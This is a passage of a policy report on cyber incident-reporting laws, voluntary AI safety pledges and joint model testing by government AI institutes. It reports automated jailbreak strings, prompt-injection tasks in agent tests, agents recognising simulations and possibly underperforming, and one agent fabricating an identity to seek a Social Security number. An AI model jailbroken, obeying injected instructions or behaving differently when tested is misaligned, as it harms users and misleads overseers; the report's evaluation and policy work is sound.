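Under NIS2, the early warning can be very short. The organisation says whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. The response team should reply within 24 hours if it can, and give advice if the organisation wants it. The 72-hour notification adds a first estimate of the damage and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report explains the probable cause and how the organisation responded.

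An incident counts as "significant" if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Organisations must therefore report some events that caused no harm, and they may report other near misses voluntarily. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to pass national laws by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for missing this deadline.

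The Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer of a product responsible for reporting. More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in 2023, arguing that a 24-hour rule would give governments a store of unrepaired flaws that spies could use or thieves could steal. The final law partly answers this objection by letting a national response team delay sharing a report with its counterparts on security grounds. The reporting period starts only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so a flaw known only to researchers, as the PHP flaws appeared to be in August, does not trigger it.

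Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 but left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents it would cover. The agency's 2024 proposal would have applied to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Businesses complained that the proposal covered too many companies, overlapped with other rules and would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA sent a final version of the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

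More than four and a half years after the law passed, no company has had to file a report under it. Congress agreed on the deadlines at the start, but deciding who has to report and what counts as an incident caused the delay. The drafters of AI reporting rules, which use similar deadlines, have to settle the same two questions.

### A directory of people to call

All three laws require reports to domestic or EU authorities. In May 2024, UN member states launched a global directory for contact between governments. More than 100 countries have joined, and each names a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can reach about a serious cyber incident.

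The UN's disarmament office manages the directory. Twice a year it checks whether the contact details still work by sending a "ping", a message that the contacts have to acknowledge. It also runs simulations in which the contacts practise asking for and giving help during an incident.

A successful ping shows that someone reads the messages, but not that this person could reach the right engineers during a real attack or would be allowed to say anything useful. Countries join voluntarily and do not have to report incidents through the directory or answer questions within a fixed time. But the directory is inexpensive, and rivals can join without trusting each other. A similar directory for AI would need to include people who can reach the developers, since a foreign ministry will rarely know what a company's AI agent was doing.

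### Evidence that reporting helps

The best-known evidence comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) could compare identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission across states from 2002 to 2009, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

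That is a modest gain, and the data are imperfect because many victims never complain to the commission. The laws could work in two ways: companies may protect data better to avoid sending an embarrassing letter, and people who receive the letter can freeze their credit or watch their accounts. The second way has no obvious counterpart for many AI incidents, because the public can do little about an agent that misbehaved during a test. The study also does not show whether confidential reports to an authority, the kind that NIS2 and CIRCIA require, reduce harm, and there is much less evidence on that question.

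Authorities often hear about only a small share of incidents. In 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of the ransomware gang Hive and could see whom it was attacking. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, said that only about 20 percent of the victims had contacted law enforcement. This measure is unusually good because it does not rely on asking companies what they failed to report, though it covers only one gang.

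The unreported attacks may also be the most serious. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that listed US companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld but other parties later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after the disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent after the withheld ones came to light. This difference is consistent with managers withholding the more damaging attacks, although investors may also have been punishing the concealment.

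### Why companies stay silent

Fear of being sued affects what companies write down as well as what they report. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who handle cyber incidents, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to produce a written report, or to leave out recommendations, in case an opponent obtained the document in court. Companies that follow this advice have less information to learn from or give to a regulator.

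Legislators have tried to reduce companies' fear of reporting. Under NIS2, the act of notifying does not itself increase an organisation's liability. CIRCIA exempts reports from public records requests and bars courts from admitting them as evidence. Companies can rely on such protection only if it lasts. A separate 2015 US law protected companies that voluntarily shared information about threats, but it expired on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it six weeks later, at first only until the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*.

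Nobody has run a good experiment on how much these protections increase reporting of cyber incidents, but there is suggestive evidence from aviation. In 2001 Denmark made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free from punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Denmark also made reporting compulsory and introduced fines for failing to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to confidentiality alone. The designers of an AI scheme would probably want to combine all of these measures anyway.

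### Where AI differs from software

Someone who receives a report of a software flaw can usually run the same version with the same input and see it fail. Some cryptographic attacks are just as easy to confirm. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a researcher can share the code for the attack on HAWK, one of the two attacks Anthropic published in July, so that anyone can check that it recovers secret keys.

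Failures in language models are harder to reproduce. The models normally choose each word partly at random, so a request that produces instructions for a weapon once may be refused the next ten times. An agent's actions also depend on its tools, its earlier messages and the websites it visited, any of which may have changed by the time an investigator tries again. A useful report would therefore need the exact model version, the settings and the full log. It should also include the number of attempts that did not produce the behaviour, because a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts can still matter in a system with millions of users.

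Fixes are also less certain for AI models. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues automated the search for gibberish strings that get past models' guardrails. Strings they developed on freely available models also worked on products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, as coordinated disclosure requires, and the companies blocked those strings, but the researchers could still generate new ones that worked. Because the underlying weakness remained, a single CVE number marked "resolved" would have misled customers.

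A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once. This is an advantage over PHP, where some sites stayed on old versions. The company loses that advantage if it has published the weights.

Incident reporting carries over to AI better than flaw disclosure does, because a company can report an event before it can explain or reproduce it. A developer can report within 24 hours that its agent entered someone else's server, then spend the next month finding out why. But a hospital that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim, while an AI developer may be reporting harm that its own product did to someone else. The developer therefore has more reason to keep quiet, and full legal protection for reporting could become immunity for the harm. The NIS2 rule fits AI better because the report adds no liability but the company remains answerable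 for what happened.

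## The first AI pledges and how far they were kept, 2023 to 2025

The first AI commitments borrowed several practices from cybersecurity. Companies promised to have people attack their models, to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and to share information about threats. The pledges rarely set deadlines, and none carried a penalty for noncompliance.

### The White House and Hiroshima lists

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised to:

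- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks
- share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by employees
- offer rewards or other encouragement to outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
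- publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their appropriate uses
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could launch a model slightly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 without having to report on it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

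That October, the G7 group of wealthy democracies published a code of conduct under its Hiroshima process. The code's 11 points cover much of the same ground as the White House list and add technical standards and data protection. The fourth point is that developers should work towards reporting incidents. Companies had signed the White House list but did not sign the code. In February 2025 the OECD introduced a questionnaire on how organisations were applying it. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers without auditing them.

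### Bletchley Park

The UK held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ between countries. They also encouraged developers to give "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans for measuring dangerous abilities. Getting the United States and China to agree on a description of the danger was an achievement, but the text was so loose that a government or company could hardly break it.

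On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers met without China. Their statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), came closer to creating duties. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to share the results with other countries where people would use the models, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Sharing would help a country that imports all its AI, but the government holding the results decides what is appropriate.

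The statement published at Bletchley contained no promise to give the UK's new institute access to models before release. The companies only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, so a developer that never contacted the institute would have broken no written term. In April 2024, however, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

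### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the most specific of these early texts. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces all eight paragraphs.

The first four pledges concern risk. Each company promised to assess its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It would describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, and the steps it would take if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

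In the other four paragraphs, the companies promised to keep improving these methods, to assign staff and resources to the work, to tell the public how they were carrying it out, and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The six questions from the start of the report get these answers:

| Question | Answer in the Seoul text |
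|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The companies that signed, for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each company judges which of its models qualify. |
| What must they do? | Assess risks, set thresholds, plan safeguards and publish a framework. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. |
| By when? | Publish the framework by the French summit, held in February 2025. Assess risks before deployment. Nothing else has a date. |
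| To whom do they report? | The public, with more detail for "trusted actors" such as the home government, "as appropriate". |
| With what proof? | The framework and public updates, minus anything that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer. |

The text fully answers only part of the third question, the date for publishing a framework. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions about release and both keep their commitments.

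### A treaty with the opposite weakness

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced a binding treaty instead. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention is binding but general, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, and leaves nearly all the detail to each state. It sets no test, threshold or reporting deadline for developers. States can apply its obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies in some other way, and they can exempt activities that protect national security. Even the clause on prohibitions only requires states to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses. States must report their actions to a conference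 of the parties, but the conference cannot fine anyone.

### Who published a framework

Outsiders could check whether companies met the Seoul deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed up days before the French summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20 signatories. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks just before the deadline. In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that 11 of the 20 had published one. Nvidia later became the twelfth, and the count was still 12 in December 2025.

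Estimates of how many companies did not keep their pledge differ slightly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. The higher count also includes IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

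Twelve out of 20 probably overstates the pledge's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul. But the rush of publications in early February suggests that the date influenced some of the others.

The list has changed little since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to June 2026, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework, and urged Mistral to publish one. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so the office may already have an unpublished framework from Mistral.

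### Why the Paris summit did not follow up

At the end of the Seoul summit, governments said they would develop proposals on severe risks to discuss in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nobody called the companies to account. The joint statement merely noted the earlier voluntary commitments.

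One reason is that the hosts wanted a different kind of meeting. France named it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, and gave much of the programme to investment, jobs and AI for public services. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

Politics had also changed in the countries behind the pledges. Rishi Sunak, who had hosted Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, lost power in July 2024. South Korea's parliament impeached his co-chair, President Yoon, that December. In Washington, the new Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, though it left the companies' voluntary promises in place. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The US and the UK declined to sign the summit's joint statement. China, which had not signed the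 governments' declaration at Seoul, signed the Paris statement, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

The Seoul text set the summit as the deadline for the frameworks but made no one there responsible for collecting them, reading them or naming the companies that had not sent one. This made it easy for the hosts to drop the subject, and nonprofits and academics took on the work instead.

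### What the frameworks contain

A published framework did not necessarily meet every part of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the companies against each part nine days after the deadline and found that most of the original 16 had fallen short, including Meta, which had published its framework on time.

The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the 12 frameworks. All of them describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Only eight give conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text mentions both development and deployment. Cohere's framework has none of these three elements. A framework without ability thresholds does not necessarily break the pledge, because companies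 can define thresholds in other ways under the Seoul text, such as by estimated risk.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, applied a tougher standard, scoring the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting what a competitor had already written down.

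A company could lose points without breaking a promise, because the Seoul text does not require many of the practices on the list, such as having a chief risk officer. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational. The scores also depend on judgement. The researchers rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

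In their frameworks, companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as a pause, or would take it "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. If a framework only rules out "unacceptable" risk, outsiders can't tell when the company has gone too far.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, splits the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every question, looking for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the answer was yes. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

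The companies scored a little over 50 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. This gap may be due more to the kinds of company that signed early than to any effect of signing, since some of the later signatories developed few or no large models.

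Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, since it may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. But the researchers point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have said more.

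Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. All 16 received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

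Vague promises made scoring harder. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children". The researchers gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count, and that companies report what they have done six months after signing. They also want companies to explain what they changed because of the pledge, since a high score may otherwise reflect only what a company was already doing.

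### Late and missing safety reports

A score based on documents can show whether a company published something and how specific it was, but not whether engineers ran the promised tests or managers acted on the results. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score worse than a careless one that publishes detailed documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it often remains unclear to outsiders whether companies follow their own frameworks.

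In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits. xAI had promised in its draft framework to share such results. It had also set specific capability thresholds in the draft, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI omitted those thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

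Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google said in its defence that the first release had been experimental. The Seoul text requires an assessment before deployment and "public transparency", but sets no date for publishing the results and does not define deployment. The parliamentarians therefore had a stronger case that Google had breached the purpose of the pledge than that it had breached the wording.

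OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and each company decides which of its models qualify. Nobody had the authority to rule on these disputes.

### Retreat from the promise to pause

In the strongest Seoul pledge, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

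Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and that several of the seven reviewers who graded the companies share its concerns. The grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for three companies, therefore deserve some caution. The finding about pauses is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. For example, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

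It is debatable whether the change broke the Seoul pledge. The text lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic gave its reasons. A company could argue that this covers any change to its framework, but if an explanation is enough to cancel the promise not to build a dangerous model, the promise only ever required companies to give notice. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies weakened their wording without a clear justification, which is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026, so an outsider also has to check which version applied on the day of a release.

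### The case for voluntary pledges

Governments obtained these pledges quickly. The White House had its first seven signatures four months after the release of GPT-4. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The pledges could also cover companies in more countries than any one law could. At Seoul, companies from the US, China, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates accepted the same text, though no legislature has power over all of them.

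Flexibility also had value, since nobody in 2023 knew which tests would prove useful. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* saw the pledges as a good first step that let policymakers watch prototypes of possible rules in use. Even supporters did not expect the pledges to be enough. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

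Wang and colleagues raise the opposing worry that a public promise can create the illusion of action and so reduce the pressure for rules. The record supports the optimists more on this point, because legislators turned the central Seoul promise into law. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

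The California law adds the penalty that the Seoul text lacked, but it largely lets each company write its own commitments. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to keep them vague. The early evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

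## Joint testing by government institutes, 2024 to 2026

At Bletchley Park, governments accepted a growing role in testing frontier models, and at Seoul they agreed to link the institutes that would do this testing. The Seoul text left the details open, suggesting that institutes "may" exchange evaluations or develop them together, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

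The members have published three joint exercises. The institutes ran all three to learn how to test a model together, not to decide whether it was safe to release.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore (harmful requests), UK (cyberattacks) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); UK, EU and Australia (cyberattacks) |
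| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for cyberattacks | Two anonymous models in each half |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm; two sets of cyberattack tasks | 156 tasks on data leaks and fraud; 119 cyberattack puzzles |
| Languages | 14 for the multilingual questions | Ten | Nine for data leaks and fraud |
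| Runs | Not stated | One per language; ten attempts at each cyberattack task | One per language; ten attempts at each cyberattack puzzle |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. Singapore's team scored it at 89.9 percent, the UK team at 94.8 percent and the US team at 96.4 percent. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

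The teams exchanged code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the causes were how the final answer was extracted from the model's text and the limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 after these were corrected.

The 89.9 percent figure would not have looked wrong on its own. The teams found the problem only because others had run the same test. A government that accepted another's certificate instead of running the test itself would lose that check.

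Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 for the UK to 82.7 for the US. The US team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. Both scores accurately described the model under the conditions each team used.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran them on two models. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked the grades in their own languages.

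*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, one model answered acceptably 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but for privacy they were weaker in English. Attempts to override instructions got past the safeguards most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

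Models often began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The grading model tended to accept these answers because of the warning. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones.

The UK led a separate set of cyberattack tests, with translations into Japanese and Korean. This time the teams agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved time reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

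### Testing agents

The network published its third exercise in July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States was not among the nine members that took part.

Singapore led the half of the testing on data leaks and fraud. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but the agent would encounter a malicious instruction while carrying it out, such as one in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools only simulated these actions, so no money or data moved.

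Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the two agents passed 46 percent and 23 percent of tasks on average. Chatbots had done much better in the previous exercise, though on different tasks. An agent could fail because it caused harm, refused a harmless task or could not work the tools, so the pass rate mixes safety with competence. With 156 tasks and a single run, the 46 percent score has a sampling margin of about eight percentage points either way.

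In the cyberattack half of the testing, agents had to break into practice systems and find a hidden string of text. Both models solved more than half of the easier set of puzzles but only about a tenth of the harder set. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than any setting the institutes varied.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), no later exercise by the whole network had appeared by October 2026. In January 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a smaller test of three agents on 12 everyday tasks, such as customer support (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The best agent met about 85 percent of the individual criteria, but only 40 percent of its runs were entirely correct and safe (TinyFish, *Agents that complete the task can still leak*). An agent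 that protects nine customers' records but leaks the tenth would score 90 percent if each record is scored separately, but zero if the whole run must be safe.

### Who runs the tests

The network's first two exercises used models that were already public. The joint tests closest to a release decision involved only the US and the UK, which examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, reports in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* that they had "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

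Even these tests were only partly joint. For Claude, the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and published only the American results on biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). They gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but other governments had to wait for the published version.

The institutes that led each of the network's exercises also ran the main tests. Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's published record and found no sign that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading guides. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of work.

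How the work is divided matters for a treaty because a government that cannot run a test has to trust the one that can. The grading models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the exercise, and have the right to publish separately and keep using the tests.

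### Why competent teams get different results

The exercises showed several ordinary causes of disagreement. Differences in prompts are the most obvious, but their effect is hard to predict. Better instructions probably explain much of the nine-point gap on the reading test, while rewording the agents' instructions in the third exercise made no significant difference.

When the institutes took away an agent's tool for running Python programs, the agent often found another way to run them. Success rates fell only slightly, but on the easier puzzles one model used 13 times as many tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and the other used 120 times as many. Under a tight token limit, removing the tool would probably have lowered success rates much more.

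Doubling an already generous token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* warns that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens, so a limit that suits one generation of models could lead testers to underestimate the next.

Faults in the test also lower scores. The instructions for one puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's, though some of those attempts might have failed anyway.

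In the third exercise, one grading model disagreed with human graders about 23 percent of the time and the other about 28 percent. Agents sometimes began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a grading model might pass it because the agent had not finished.

Translation can change what a question tests. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked because the copyright had expired in Canada. In tests of agents, translators also have to keep tasks and tools consistent. If they translate a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent cannot find the customer.

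### How the number of attempts changes a score

In the third exercise, agents often solved a puzzle on some attempts but not others. This happened on 39 of the 79 easier puzzles for one model and 45 for the other.

Here is an invented example with similar proportions. An agent faces 100 tasks. It always solves 30, never solves 20, and has a 20 percent chance of solving each of the remaining 50 on any attempt. The chance that it solves one of those 50 at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Its score therefore depends on the rule:

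| What counts as solving a task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Success on all ten attempts | 30% |
| Success on a single attempt | 40% |
| Success on at least one of five attempts | 64% |
| Success on at least one of ten attempts | 75% |

The agent is the same in every row. The right rule depends on the risk. A criminal can ask for attack code ten times and needs only one answer that works, so "at least one of ten" suits a test of dangerous abilities. An assistant that handles medical records should protect them every time, so "all ten" is closer to what a hospital needs. Two governments that use a 50 percent threshold without agreeing on the number of attempts could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

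### What the network agreed, and its new name

In San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of measurement. The UK became the network's coordinator.

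The network set out eight areas of agreement in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- publish their methods and reasons so that others can repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its performance in normal use
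- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists
- give the uncertainty in their results and make tests resemble real conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Most of these practices respond to problems the institutes had met in their own exercises. They cover how to test, not whether anyone must, so an institute could follow all eight without examining a new frontier model. NIST called the consensus preliminary, and the network left open what evaluators should keep secret, what they should prioritise on a small budget, and how they should test whole AI systems rather than models alone.

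In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a more detailed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because tuning prompts on the final questions inflates the score. It also advises them to keep full logs and record the exact model version and settings.

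The guide gives useful advice on differing prompts: teams should always grade answers the same way, but may use whichever prompts work best for a model if they want to know the most it can do. The guide does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the areas that matter most for incidents in which agents break into other people's systems. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

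### Models that recognise a test

Some agents in the third exercise appeared to know that their surroundings were simulated. In the English tests, the institutes noticed at least two cases with one model and five with the other. One agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly.

That agent may have gone along with a harmful request because it took the situation for an exercise, in which case the test overstated the danger. Tests that understate the danger are more worrying for regulators. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 20 percent of real jobs but in only 1 percent of the tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Examiners would measure a leak rate of 2.9 percent, so the agent would pass under a 5 percent limit even though its real rate is four times that.

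Examiners can make the simulated tools more realistic and search transcripts for remarks about being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network's guide describes measuring such recognition as an open research problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings.

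The problem affects tests of ability and behaviour differently. A model that produces working attack code has the ability whether or not it detected the test, but one that fails may be either incapable or deliberately underperforming. A high score on a dangerous ability is therefore a sound reason to require safeguards, but a low score should not be enough to excuse a developer from them. A pass on a behaviour test is weak evidence either way unless records from monitored real use support it.

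### Shared tests or secret ones

Shared tests make results comparable and divide the work among the institutes. For the third exercise, they translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, which few governments could have done alone in eight languages.

Some tests are dangerous to share. A good set of questions about biological weapons points readers towards useful knowledge, and the results may show what a government knows about such weapons. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive biological, chemical and cyberattack material. Political rivalry also makes sharing harder. In its statement on the network, NIST refers to countering "authoritarian influence", and China is not a member of the network.

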